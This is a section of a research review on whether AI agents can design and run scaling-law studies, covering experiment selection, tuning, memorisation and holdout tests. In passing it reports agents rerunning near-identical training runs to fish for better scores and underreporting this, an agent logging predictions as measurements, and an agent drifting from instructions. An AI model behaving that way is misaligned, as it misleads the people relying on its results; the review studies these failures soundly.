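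### Letting a program choose the measurements

*Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) comes closer to such a test by dividing the work between a language model and a program. Its 576 trials used the simplest kind of *NewtonBench* task, in which the agent chooses the inputs to a hidden equation and receives exact outputs.

In this procedure, the program first varies one input at a time, taking at least one more measurement than there are inputs. It fits a power law to these results and shows the fit to the language model, which proposes up to five equations. The program then chooses up to four new settings of the inputs from a list of 2,048, either at random or where the equations' predictions differ most. Measuring stops after at most eight turns. The language model then gives the final equation in response to a fresh prompt, which contains the measurements and any draft law but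 not the earlier conversation.

The table shows the medium-difficulty results for two older OpenAI models that could also run their own code. Each row covers 24 trials. "Variance" and "pairwise" are two ways of measuring disagreement. The error is on a logarithmic scale, so for large outputs, an error of 2.5 means predictions are typically off by a factor of about 12, and an error of 0.2 means a factor of about 1.2.

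| Model | Who chose the measurements | Measurements per trial | Mean error | Correct equations (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Agent | 22.5 | 2.514 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Program, variance | 8.3 | 0.189 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Program, pairwise | 8.3 | 0.155 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Program, random | 9.0 | 0.263 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Agent | 43.0 | 0.626 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Program, variance | 9.2 | 0.115 | 10 |
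| GPT-4.1 | Program, pairwise | 8.3 | 0.118 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | Program, random | 9.2 | 0.213 | 11 |

On average over the three program versions, the procedure reduced the number of measurements from 22.5 to 8.6 with GPT-4.1-mini and from 43.0 to 8.9 with GPT-4.1. The mean error fell to 0.202 and 0.149, respectively. The procedure used fewer measurements in all 12 areas of physics, but it found more correct equations in only a few. With GPT-4.1, the number of correct equations hardly changed.

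Choosing experiments at random worked almost as well as choosing them by disagreement. It led to about as many correct equations, though the predictions were somewhat less accurate on these tasks. On the easy tasks, random choice had the lowest error of all. So most of the improvement must come from other parts of the procedure.

One of those parts is the automatic power-law fit, which can reveal much of an equation's structure. The ordinary agents did not get this fit. Another is the limit of four measurements per batch. The ordinary agents could request as many as they liked, so some of the saving follows directly from the rules. The limit may also have led to better choices. When Liu and colleagues capped how much data an agent could request at once, the share of problems it solved exactly rose from 21% to 64%, and the share of attempts with at least one properly controlled experiment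 rose from 22% to 73%.

Other work has found a larger benefit from choosing experiments by disagreement. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) has language models propose several competing laws and then runs the experiment on which the laws' predictions differ most. Removing this step substantially lowered performance on all three of the paper's benchmarks, including *NewtonBench*. Mandve and Fernando may have found a different result because their random version used the same opening measurements and power-law fit. Their comparison is also so small that one more correct equation changes a row by four percentage points.

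*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) uses the language model only to propose new formulas when the existing ones predict badly. A program fits the formulas and gives each a weight that depends on its fit and its number of constants. It then picks the experiment on which the weighted formulas disagree most. On a benchmark of chemical reaction laws with seven inputs, this system predicted new experiments more accurately than LLM-AutoSciLab did with the same number of measurements. It was also more accurate than a language model that chose its own experiments and predicted the outcomes directly. The systems also fit and predict differently, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of how they choose experiments.

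None of these three studies involved scaling laws. In the tests by Mandve and Fernando, every measurement counted the same, there was no noise, and the final test used inputs from the same range as the measurements. In scaling-law research, the most informative pilot run may require thousands of times the compute of the least informative one, so a procedure that saves measurements would not necessarily save compute. The targets also lie outside the range that the agent has enough compute to measure. The same division of labour should still work, because an agent could propose candidate formulas and a program like SL² could use them to choose the next pilot run.

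### What a recorded pool leaves out

Because the active setting replays finished experiments, an agent can choose only runs that somebody has already done. If no run in the pool distinguishes between two formulas, the agent cannot design one that does. Replay also prevents the agent from wasting compute on a run that crashes or on a badly chosen configuration that nobody tried.

The cost assigned to each experiment is only approximate. For 12 of the 30 tasks, Meng and colleagues calculated it as 6ND, and for one task they used the number of parameters because the compute was unknown. Each checkpoint can be counted as the whole training run up to that point, even when the agent selects several from the same run. Selecting checkpoints at 10, 20 and 40 billion tokens would then count as 70 billion tokens of training, although a developer would get all three from a single run of 40 billion. The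 cost share also leaves out the cost of running the agent and the time spent waiting for training to finish.

A recorded pool also removes the choice between trying something new and repeating an earlier run to average out noise, because a repeated run always returns the same number. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested this choice with five language models in a simulated laboratory. Each model had 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates. On an artificial set of candidates, three of the models used 75% to 94% of their measurements on candidates they had already tested, compared with 24% and 38% for two simple scripted strategies. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used only 14% on repeats and often picked a winner it had measured just once. All five models ended up with a worse candidate than the simplest script did.

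The three models that repeated too much seem to have run out of new candidates to suggest. A running summary of their measurements hardly changed their behaviour, but a list of untried candidates reduced repeats in all three. On real protein data, the list also led two of them to much better final choices. The price list in the active setting gives agents this kind of help from the start, whereas an agent that plans its own training runs has to think of configurations itself.

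## Can agents carry out a whole scaling study, including the training runs?

Agents have written training code, tuned models and trained new ones. But as of early December 2026, no published study seems to have had an agent train its own pilot models and predict the result of a larger run, and then checked the prediction. The existing evidence comes from simulations and from tests that score a single trained model or method.

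### What a full study demands

An agent that trains its own models, rather than using recorded results, has to devise the configurations, write and debug the code, and keep the runs going. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes similar demands for post-training, the further training that adapts a general language model to particular tasks. The agent has to plan several rounds of work, prepare data, run stable jobs, evaluate checkpoints and keep track of its experiments over many hours.

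The agent also needs a measure of performance that is comparable across runs. Loss per token is not comparable if the runs use different tokenizers. Suppose one model reads a 1,000-byte text as 250 tokens with a loss of 2.0 per token, and another reads it as 200 tokens with a loss of 2.4 per token. The second model has the higher loss per token but predicts the text better, because its total loss is 480 rather than 500. Chai (2026) avoided this problem in *SWE-PreTrain* by measuring bits per byte on the commands and edits in 495 held-out coding-agent sessions. Chai used this measure to guide the whole development of a series of small models before testing any of them on a standard software-repair benchmark. On that benchmark, the model with 22.8 million non-embedding parameters solved 3 of 91 tasks, and one with 905 million solved 34.

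Some runs will not finish. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents had 1,000 GPU-hours each (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour) to train language models. Of their 5,391 jobs, 73% finished, 12% were interrupted by the cluster to free processors for other work, 8% were cancelled and 6% failed. An agent fitting a scaling law has to notice which runs stopped early, because the last loss of an unfinished run is usually higher than the loss it would have reached by the end.

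Other failures appear only at larger scales. The developers of Marin 32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, mostly reused the recipe from their 8-billion-parameter model. Much of it transferred, but the loss became unstable between about 70,000 and 80,000 training steps, and they had to change the setup partway through the run. An agent that fitted a scaling law to the loss from such an unstable period would underestimate the benefit of scaling, but dropping the run would remove one of its most informative results.

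Current agents are fairly good at this kind of monitoring but not reliable. According to OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs trained models.

### How poor tuning bends the curve

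A run can also finish normally but give a misleading result because its settings were unsuitable. Suppose that well-tuned runs follow the high-floor law from the earlier example, 2 + x^(−0.5), where x is compute as a multiple of the smallest run's. An agent finds the best learning rate at x = 1 and reuses it for the larger pilot runs, although it becomes less suitable as compute increases. The losses in this example are invented.

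| Compute x | Well-tuned loss | Loss with the reused learning rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.500 | 2.505 | 0.005 |
| 16 | 2.250 | 2.282 | 0.032 |
| 64 | 2.125 | 2.182 | 0.057 |

The law 2.1 + 0.9x^(−0.576) fits the poorly tuned runs almost perfectly. At x = 1,024 it predicts a loss of 2.12, while a well-tuned target run would reach 2.03. The poor tuning has raised the apparent floor from 2.0 to 2.1, and the fitting error does not reveal this. Holding out the run at x = 64 would not expose the problem either, since that run lies on the same wrong curve.

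This mistake can lead a developer to choose the worse of two architectures. Suppose a rival architecture follows the law 2.05 + x^(−0.5), and the agent tunes it properly at every scale. The rival would reach 2.08 at the target, as its fitted law predicts. The first architecture could reach 2.03, but its fitted law predicts 2.12, so the developer would choose the rival.

Careful tuning takes a lot of compute. One run at each of the four scales takes 85 units, and trying five learning rates at each takes 425 units, or about 40% of the target run's compute. An agent could instead try five learning rates at each of the three smaller scales, use the trend in the best learning rate to set the rate at x = 64, and add two runs there, one with a higher rate and one with a lower rate. That takes 297 units. If either of the extra runs has a clearly lower loss, the trend was wrong and the agent has to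 tune further before fitting the law.

### Can an agent tune the runs?

In simulations, an agent that uses a statistical optimiser tunes settings at least as well as the optimiser alone. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, gave a language model control of a program for Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses the model's prediction and uncertainty for each possible setting to choose the next experiment. Their agent, Sara, can get suggestions from the program, reject them, narrow the range of settings or propose its own experiment.

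One of their tests involved choosing seven settings for a neural network, including the learning rate, batch size and number of layers. Each method had 80 attempts to find the settings with the highest accuracy. A statistical model supplied the accuracies, so no network was trained during the search. The table shows how far the accuracy of each method's best settings was below the highest known accuracy, in percentage points, as the median of ten repeats on three datasets.

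| Method | Airlines | Covertype | Dionis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings spread evenly over the range | 2.29 | 10.40 | 12.52 |
| Ax (standard Bayesian optimisation) | 1.30 | 3.63 | 3.01 |
| LLAMBO (language model without an optimiser) | 1.21 | 3.38 | 4.95 |
| Sara with Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.21 | 3.50 | 2.60 |
| Sara with GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 3.41 | 2.42 |

Sara finished only slightly ahead of Ax, but its lead was larger early in the search because it received a description of the network and started with settings that an experienced researcher might try. This early lead matters in a scaling study because there may be only two or three attempts at the largest pilot runs. When Brunzema and colleagues withheld such descriptions, Sara did about as well as Ax, while LLAMBO sometimes did worse than random sampling on their synthetic problems.

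They also found that, in early experiments, the agent occasionally recorded the program's prediction as if it were a measured result. Explicitly forbidding this in the instructions worked, but in a scaling study even one such entry would make the law look better supported than it is. A safer design would have the training program write each result directly to the data file. Sara also tended to run several experiments in a loop without thinking about each result, and the instructions reduced but did not eliminate this.

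### Changing the question partway through

Brunzema and colleagues also gave Sara a synthetic scaling-law study, which simulated loss and compute instead of training real models. Sara first looked for the configuration with the lowest loss within a fixed compute limit. Partway through, a new instruction changed the goal to mapping the trade-off between loss and compute under new constraints.

The second goal is closer to what a scaling law needs. Consider four invented runs:

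| Run | Compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 3.1 |
| B | 400 | 2.9 |
| C | 500 | 3.0 |
| D | 900 | 2.7 |

With a compute limit of 700, B is the best run, and D exceeds the limit. If the goal is instead to map the trade-off between compute and loss, A, B and D are all useful, because no other run has both lower compute and lower loss than any of them. C is not useful, because B has both lower compute and lower loss. A, B and D form the Pareto front, the set of best available compromises.

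Sara made compute a second quantity to minimise instead of a limit, and revised the other constraints. It also switched to a selection rule that favours experiments likely to extend the Pareto front. The program stores the raw results separately from the goal, so Sara could keep all its earlier experiments.

This ability is useful, but the demonstration was limited. A person decided to change the question, and Sara only had to carry out the instruction. Researchers often have to make that decision themselves from the results. For example, they may find that the best learning rate depends on batch size, so a planned law for learning rate alone would be of little use. The demonstration also ended with a map of the trade-off and did not test a forecast at a larger scale.

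### Agents that train real models

Several recent tests involve real training. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, agents had to invent a post-training method that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and neither had seen the recent paper that introduced SDPO (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

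GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous assessment. But it slowed training, and the part of the method that counted achieved only 15% at a similar training time. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still did not match its results, which suggests that agents have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

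Both agents also repeated nearly identical runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention its own.

The same behaviour would be especially harmful in a scaling study, because extrapolation magnifies small errors. Suppose an agent has one pilot run each at x = 4 and x = 16, and both match the high-floor law exactly. It then trains the model at x = 64 five times and keeps only the lowest loss. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of five will be about 0.023 too low on average. A law fitted through the three results would then predict a loss of 1.96 at x = 1,024 instead of the correct 2.03, an error about three times as large as the one at x = 64. The agent could avoid this error by recording every repeat and fitting the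 law to their average.

Agents have done better on tasks with a clearer goal. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models on a public contest to improve the optimiser that trains a small language model. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record in 8.7 days. Judging by its score at 24 hours, it had closed about 41% by then. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 35.9% of the gap and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%.

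In *RSI Arena*, GPT-6 Astra trained a model that closed a median of 76% of the gap to Nvidia's instruction-trained model across 12 benchmarks. Across the ten agents, GPU-hours had almost no correlation with progress on the benchmarks (−0.01). Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, but people preferred its model to those of two agents that had each used about 1,000. This suggests that a large budget helps only if the agent can tell which runs are worth doing.

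None of these three tests measures how well an agent predicts scaling. An agent can produce an excellent small model without knowing how its recipe would perform at 100 times the compute. An agent that forecasts a mediocre recipe's results very accurately could still score badly.

One task in *Singularity-Bench* (2026) comes somewhat closer. The agent has to design and train a language model from scratch in 12 hours on four Nvidia GB300 processors, and it chooses the model's size itself. A model that is too large would train on too little text in that time, while one that is too small would stop benefiting from more text. The agent could choose the size by running a small scaling study or by recalling a published ratio of tokens to parameters. The benchmark scores only the result, so a good score would not show which method the agent used.

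### The closest case so far

The startup Mirendil has probably come closest to a real scaling study run by agents. In October 2026 it announced Mirendil-Base, a coding model that one researcher and a set of agents trained from scratch in three and a half months, using less than $10 million of compute. Yang's Chinese-language article *Silicon Valley Startup Mirendil Shows That Large-Scale Pretraining No Longer Needs a Huge Team* (2026) reports that the agents did more than 99% of the coding, debugging and troubleshooting. The researcher kept the main decisions, including which ideas to pursue and which results to trust, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026).

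Mirendil was also training two larger models, which were 80% and 19% complete at the time of the announcement. Yang reports that the models had so far improved as expected from scaling, but does not give the predicted or measured losses or say whether the agents or the researcher made the prediction. Losses from unfinished runs are also weak evidence about the final loss, because loss often falls noticeably when the learning rate is lowered near the end of training. The finished models could provide a proper test if Mirendil published its original forecasts alongside the results.

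A smaller test would not need a company's budget. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 60 billion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOPs, or about 750 GPU-hours on an Nvidia H100 processor running at a realistic 4 × 10^14 FLOPs per second. A pilot run with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens takes 7.5 GPU-hours. If InnovationEval's 3,000 GPU-hours were on H100s, they would cover 100 pilot runs and the target run, with half left over.

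The agent would have to submit its forecast, with a range of uncertainty, before anyone trained the target model. One baseline would be a fixed grid of pilot runs with the same total compute. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, Power-Law Entropy Search, would be a harder baseline to beat. A single accurate forecast could be luck, so the test would need several targets, preferably with different architectures.

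## Can a good score hide a law that was memorised or overfitted?

A law can predict the target runs well and still be a poor guide to the next problem. The model may have recalled a published formula instead of inferring one from the data. The formula may fit the tested runs but give absurd predictions elsewhere, or the agent may have tried so many formulas that one did well by luck. Most of the evidence about these problems comes from other sciences, and only part of it applies to scaling laws.

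### What a model could remember

The agents in SLDBench v2 had no internet access. But Meng and colleagues built the tasks from public papers, code and training logs, which the models may well have been trained on, and they report no test for memorisation.

Remembering a functional form is mostly harmless, since a human expert also starts from known formulas. Remembering the constants is more serious, because researchers often fit a published law to all their runs, including runs that a benchmark later hides. In the earlier example, the high-floor and low-floor laws agree on the pilot runs at x = 1 and x = 4 but predict losses of 2.03 and 1.47 at x = 1,024. An agent that remembers a floor of 2.0 from a paper would correctly choose the high-floor law and score almost perfectly, although nothing in its data favours that law. If the next architecture had a floor of 1.0, its two pilot runs could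 look the same, and the agent would still predict 2.03 instead of 1.47.

Memory of the target results is unlikely to explain the high passive scores. An agent that remembered those results would not need any data, yet all eight systems did much worse in the active tests, where they had to choose their own data. Memory of the functional forms may still have contributed to the passive scores.

A developer's own runs are usually unpublished, so a model cannot have memorised their results. The main danger for the developer is that benchmark scores overstate how well an agent will do on new data.

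### How much do models recall?

Huang and colleagues measured recall directly in SciLaws-Bench, their September 2026 benchmark of 118 scientific problems. They gave each model the names, units, descriptions and typical ranges of the variables, but no data, and asked for the standard formula. A model counted as recalling a formula if at least three of its five answers had the same structure as the best published formula, whatever the constants.

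All fourteen models recalled the same 11 formulas, and no model recalled any of another 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, 44.1% of the formulas, and GPT-6 recalled 33.9%. On AI Feynman, an older collection of textbook physics equations, GPT-6 recalled 76.0%, so a high score there is weak evidence of discovery.

Nobody seems to have published such an audit for scaling laws. Models might well recall scaling laws more often than the laws in SciLaws-Bench, because many scaling papers use one of two famous formulas or a variation on them. An audit would need only a description of each task's variables and a few answers from each model.

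Researchers have also tried to make recall harder. LLM-SRBench, an influential 2025 benchmark, contains familiar equations rewritten in unfamiliar forms, along with synthetic ones. But *A-SR* (2026), which presents a system for finding equations, points out that variable names, units and descriptions can still give a formula away. *LLM-ACES* (2026), a similar project for systems that change over time, therefore replaced all the names with generic labels. With the original names, its model had exactly reproduced 31 of 120 textbook equations and 17 of 63 from another standard collection, which the paper interprets as a sign of recall.

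Renaming parameters and tokens as x₁ and x₂ would not be enough to stop an agent from recalling a memorised scaling law. A row with the values 70 billion and 1.4 trillion is still recognisable as Chinchilla, so the numbers would need rescaling too. Hiding the names also prevents the agent from applying knowledge it ought to use, for example that more data normally lowers the loss.

### Laws that no model could have seen

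A stronger test uses laws that do not appear in any textbook or paper. Huang and colleagues created one for each of their problems by adding new structure to a published formula. They fitted the altered law to real data, and agents then ran simulated experiments to find it. When all fourteen models could recall the published formula, agents recovered at least that part of the law in 92% of attempts, compared with 61% when no model could. But they recovered the full law in 12% to 13% of attempts, however well known the published formula was. In one problem about how liquids absorb light, every model found the published formula but none found the full law.

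The same could happen with scaling laws. In Farseer, for example, the benefit of extra data depends on model size, whereas in the 2022 formula it does not. An agent that remembered the 2022 formula could come close to a good fit and still miss that dependence.

*NewtonBench* alters 12 well-known laws of physics, for instance by changing an exponent or replacing an addition with a multiplication. Repeated changes produce 108 laws at three levels of difficulty. GPT-5 did best of the 2025 models in the published results. When the law stood alone, GPT-5 found the correct form in 90.3% of attempts at the easy level and 87.5% at the hard level, so moving further from the familiar law made little difference. When the law was part of a complex system, the success rate fell from 72.9% at the easy level to 40.3% at the hard level. The harder laws are also more complicated, so this drop doesn't measure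 the effect of memory alone.

The benchmark *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) went further and generated whole systems from private random seeds. One is an ecosystem with two populations and two hidden food supplies. An agent has a budget for experiments and proposes equations, and a standard program fits their constants. Its final model has to predict experiments under more extreme conditions, under interventions or over longer periods, with an error below a tenth of the system's normal variation in most cases. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of 80 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and seven other models solved between 17 and 24.

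Current models can therefore find laws that they cannot have memorised. But most of these systems change over time, while a scaling law relates a few fixed choices to one outcome. The systems in Unsatz most like scaling laws are the 16 static and causal ones. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each solved nine of these, showing no advantage over a set of older classical and neural methods that together solved ten.

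### Accurate formulas that break the rules

Even a newly discovered formula can be scientifically unsound. For formulas based on real data, SciLaws-Bench therefore adds a validity score to the accuracy score described earlier. The accuracy score, called fit here, is out of 100, and 50 means a tie with the strongest published formula.

The validity score is the percentage of items that a formula satisfies on a checklist drawn from the scientific literature. An item might require the predictions to stay positive or to approach a certain limit. GPT-5.4-mini marks the checklist and can run the formula to test its behaviour. On a sample of 892 items, it agreed with the majority of five experts 92% of the time. A formula that hides a lookup table or too many constants gets a validity score of 0.

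The table also includes the score for recovering the altered laws, where 50 means the agent found the published part and 100 means it found everything.

| Model | Fit | Validity | Altered law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 78.7 | 47.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.0 | 81.3 | 49.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1 | 80.9 | 48.1 |

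GPT-5.6 Sol scores 11 points below GPT-6 on fit but only two points below it on validity. GPT-6 is clearly better than GPT-5.5 at recovering altered laws, but the differences between them in fit and validity are small enough to be due to chance.

Fit is also a poor guide to validity on individual problems. Huang and colleagues compared 9,279 pairs of formulas, each pair from two models that had different fit scores on the same problem. The better-fitting formula also had the higher validity score in 53.6% of pairs, counting ties in validity as half, where 50% would mean no relationship. Ties pull this figure towards 50%, so the agreement is somewhat stronger among pairs that differ in validity. The figure rises to 66.4% when the fit scores are at least 40 points apart.

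One problem concerns how readily gold captures neutrons at different energies. Capture peaks sharply at certain energies, called resonances. Qwen3.7-Max submitted the best-fitting formula of any model, with a fit score of 73. However, the formula included a second resonance near 47 electronvolts that is not in the data. It satisfied two of the five checklist items and failed the check for hidden flexibility, so its validity score was 0.

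Valid formulas can also predict badly. In a problem about the proton, GPT-5.4-mini had 37 measurements and tried several formulas, all with a typical error of about 0.012 on them. At the largest test input, only 3.2 times the largest input in the data, the formulas' predictions ranged from 0.09 to 1.02. The formula it submitted passed the whole checklist but had a fit score of 44. Eight of the fourteen models had a fit score of 0 on this problem, and seven of those had perfect validity.

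### Checks for a scaling law

A developer can run similar checks on a scaling law before trusting it. The predicted loss should never fall below zero, and predicted accuracy should stay between 0 and 100%. Adding parameters or fresh data should not raise the loss if training is well tuned. The loss of a fixed-size model should level off as the data grow without limit, since a model of limited size cannot learn everything. These checks are best applied at scales well beyond the target run, because a faulty law may still look reasonable at the target.

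Suppose the true law is again 2 + x^(−0.5), and the agent has exact results at x = 1, 4, 16 and 64. It fits four laws by least squares, using the logarithm of the loss for the power law without a floor:

| Law | Constants | Largest error on the pilot runs | Prediction at x = 1,024 (true: 2.03) | Behaviour at larger x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic in log x | 3 | 0.02 | 2.49 | Rises from about x = 67 |
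| Cubic in log x | 4 | 0 | 1.75 | Below zero from about x = 25,000 |
| Power law without a floor | 2 | 0.10 | 1.64 | Falls towards zero |
| Power law with a floor | 3 | 0 | 2.03 | Levels off at 2.0 |

The quadratic fits every pilot run to within 1%, but it predicts that the loss will start to rise just beyond the largest run. The cubic fits the runs perfectly and gives a plausible loss at the target, but it eventually predicts a negative loss. The power law without a floor predicts a loss that stays positive and always falls, but its prediction at the target is less accurate than the cubic's. These checks can therefore eliminate bad laws but not identify the most accurate of the rest.

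Some of the checks have exceptions. Loss can rise if the developer repeats the same text too many times, and it is normally lowest at an intermediate learning rate. Scaling laws also have fewer established constraints than laws of physics, so a checklist for them would be shorter and catch fewer mistakes. SLDBench v2 uses no such checklist and scores a law only by its R².

### Trying many formulas on the same few runs

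The more formulas an agent tests on the same holdout, the more the lowest measured error understates that formula's true error. Suppose every formula has a true typical error of 0.05, and their errors on individual runs are independent and normally distributed. The table shows the typical measured error of the best-scoring formula.

| Formulas tried | Holdout of 5 runs | Holdout of 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
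| 1 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.038 |

With 100 formulas and five runs, the winner looks more than three times as accurate as it is. In practice the effect is smaller, because similar formulas make similar errors. But the problem follows from arithmetic, so it applies to research on scaling laws as much as to any other science.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes the same danger for agents that develop machine-learning models and repeatedly evaluate them on one validation set. It notes that the gap between validation and true performance could in principle be large, and investigates why it usually stays small.

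*AIRA_2* (2026), which presents a research agent of this kind, reproduced a decline in test performance during long searches when agents calculated their own scores on changing splits of the data. The decline disappeared when the scores came from a fixed set of data that the agent could not see. The agent's chosen solution still ranked about four percentile points below the best available one, but *AIRA_2* attributes this remaining gap to noise in the scores rather than overfitting, because test performance no longer declined as the search continued.

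These results are only partly reassuring for scaling laws, because a typical machine-learning task may have thousands of validation examples, while a developer may be able to afford only a handful of large pilot runs.

Choosing by the error on the fitted data is even worse. Ji and colleagues describe an agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that revised its model of an ecosystem, cutting the error on the fitted data by 76% but raising the test error from 0.29 to 126. The revision removed a term that kept one population stable, so the predicted population grew without limit under conditions the agent had never tried.

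In 235 of the 510 investigations in which an agent submitted more than one model, the final model predicted worse than an earlier one. These agents could not run their own code, and the only measure they received was the error on the fitted data. An agent that fits scaling laws can at least set aside some runs to test its law on.

Agents also overlook good formulas they have already found. Huang and colleagues recovered the formulas each model tried along the way on 66 problems and scored them on the test data. For GPT-5.4-mini, the best formula scored on average 14 points higher on fit than the one it submitted. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was only three to four points. These gaps somewhat overstate what the agents missed, because choosing the best formula by its test score favours lucky ones, as in the table above.

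In one case, GPT-5.5 had to find an altered law for the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide. It fitted an exponential curve, which was the right family, but then submitted a quadratic. The two curves can look much alike over the range of the data, but they diverge when extrapolated.

### A holdout that the agent never sees

A better safeguard is to keep some data away from the agent until the search is over and then use them once. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tested this on economic forecasts. The task was to combine 23 forecasters' predictions of euro-area economic growth into one better prediction, and a simple average is well known to be hard to beat.

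In three separate searches, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 repeatedly edited one script, and a fixed program measured the script's error on forecasts for 2000 to 2016. A log recorded all 661 experiments, including the failures. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, then scored the three final rules on them. In the table, an error of 1 equals that of the simple average.

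| Search | Experiments | Error during the search | Error on the holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

Two of the three rules still beat the simple average, but by much less than during the search. The third did worse than the average. It had scored better than the first rule during the search, so nobody could have identified the failure from the search scores alone. At the end of the third search, the agent had blended in a second method, which lowered the error on the old data but raised it on the new.

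The evidence for the two successful rules is weak. If they were no better than the average, chance would produce leads this large about 18% and 13% of the time. The third rule's failure is also uncertain, because its error was 0.962 when Shin rebuilt the dataset from newer sources. Some of the decline may reflect changes in the economy rather than overfitting. Opus 4.6 may also have learned about the years after 2016 in training, even though the data for those years were hidden from the agent.

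The log also showed that the agent did not keep to its instructions. Shin had told it to tune one particular method without combining that method with others, but all three searches drifted from this instruction as improvements became harder to find. A developer who asks for a simple sum of power laws may likewise get something else, and a complete log would show when the agent departed from the request.

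The largest pilot runs are the natural holdout for a scaling law. The developer should keep their results outside the agent's workspace, let the agent finish its search on the smaller runs, and then score the final law once on the largest runs. If the law fails and the agent resumes its search knowing this, the holdout becomes part of the search and the next test needs new runs.

Holding out the largest run for the test removes a large share of the pilot data. In the design with runs at x = 1, 4, 16 and 64, the last run uses 64 of the 85 units of compute. Without it, the agent has only three runs, and a law with three constants can typically fit those exactly. The developer can refit the constants to all four runs after the test, but the refitted law has not been tested, and even the original law was tested only up to x = 64, not at the target of x = 1,024.

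### Is prediction all a planner needs?

One could reply that a planner needs an accurate prediction and has no reason to care whether the formula is true or where it came from. Unsatz provides good evidence for this view. Of the 230 final models that passed its hidden tests, 224 contained different terms from the true model and 25 had a different number of hidden variables, yet these models still predicted unfamiliar conditions well.

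*NewtonBench* provides similar evidence. With more noise added to the measurements, GPT-5-mini found the correct formula less often, but its prediction error stayed fairly stable.

The reply holds when the planner uses the law only for the kind of prediction the tests covered, with the same training recipe, a similar range of scales and the same predicted quantity. It fails when the planner uses the law to answer a different question, such as how to divide compute between parameters and data.

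The two laws from the earlier example of training at 20 tokens per parameter would get practically the same score on a holdout at that ratio, however large its runs were, but they imply very different optimal ratios. One has A = 400 and B = 400, and the other has A = 200 and B = 891. With both exponents at 0.3, the loss for a fixed amount of compute is lowest when the two penalties are equal, which happens at (B/A)^(1/0.3) tokens per parameter. That is 1 token per parameter under the first law and about 145 under the second. To find out which of these to use, the developer needs a holdout run at a ratio very different from 20.

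## How large can the error be when a law is used to plan a much larger run?

A planner uses a scaling law to predict the loss of the target run and to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. Choosing a model half the best size because of an error in the law can raise the loss very little. But a 1% error in the predicted loss can lead to a twofold error in the estimated compute needed to reach that loss.

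### The best size for a fixed budget

Since training compute is C = 6ND, a model with N parameters can train on D = C/(6N) tokens. Putting this into the 2022 formula leaves N as the only variable:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A larger model lowers the second term but raises the third, because fewer tokens fit in the budget. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, which is where the derivative is zero:

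αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Solving for N gives the best size:

N* = G (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β))

The best model size therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute.

The 2022 paper gives β as 0.28, rounded from 0.2849 in its source file. *Chinchilla Scaling* shows that this rounding alone raises the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* also refits the formula to 240 runs, using sizes and losses read off a chart in the 2022 paper. The table compares the unrounded original constants with the refitted ones at a pilot budget of 10^21 FLOPs and at 1,000 times that budget.

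| | Original constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A, α | 406.4, 0.339 | 482.0, 0.348 |
| B, β | 410.7, 0.285 | 2,085, 0.366 |
| Exponent for the best size | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Best size at 10^21 FLOPs | 2.2 billion | 2.8 billion |
| Loss at 10^21 FLOPs | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| Best size at 10^24 FLOPs | 52 billion | 96 billion |
| Tokens per parameter at 10^24 FLOPs | 62 | 18 |
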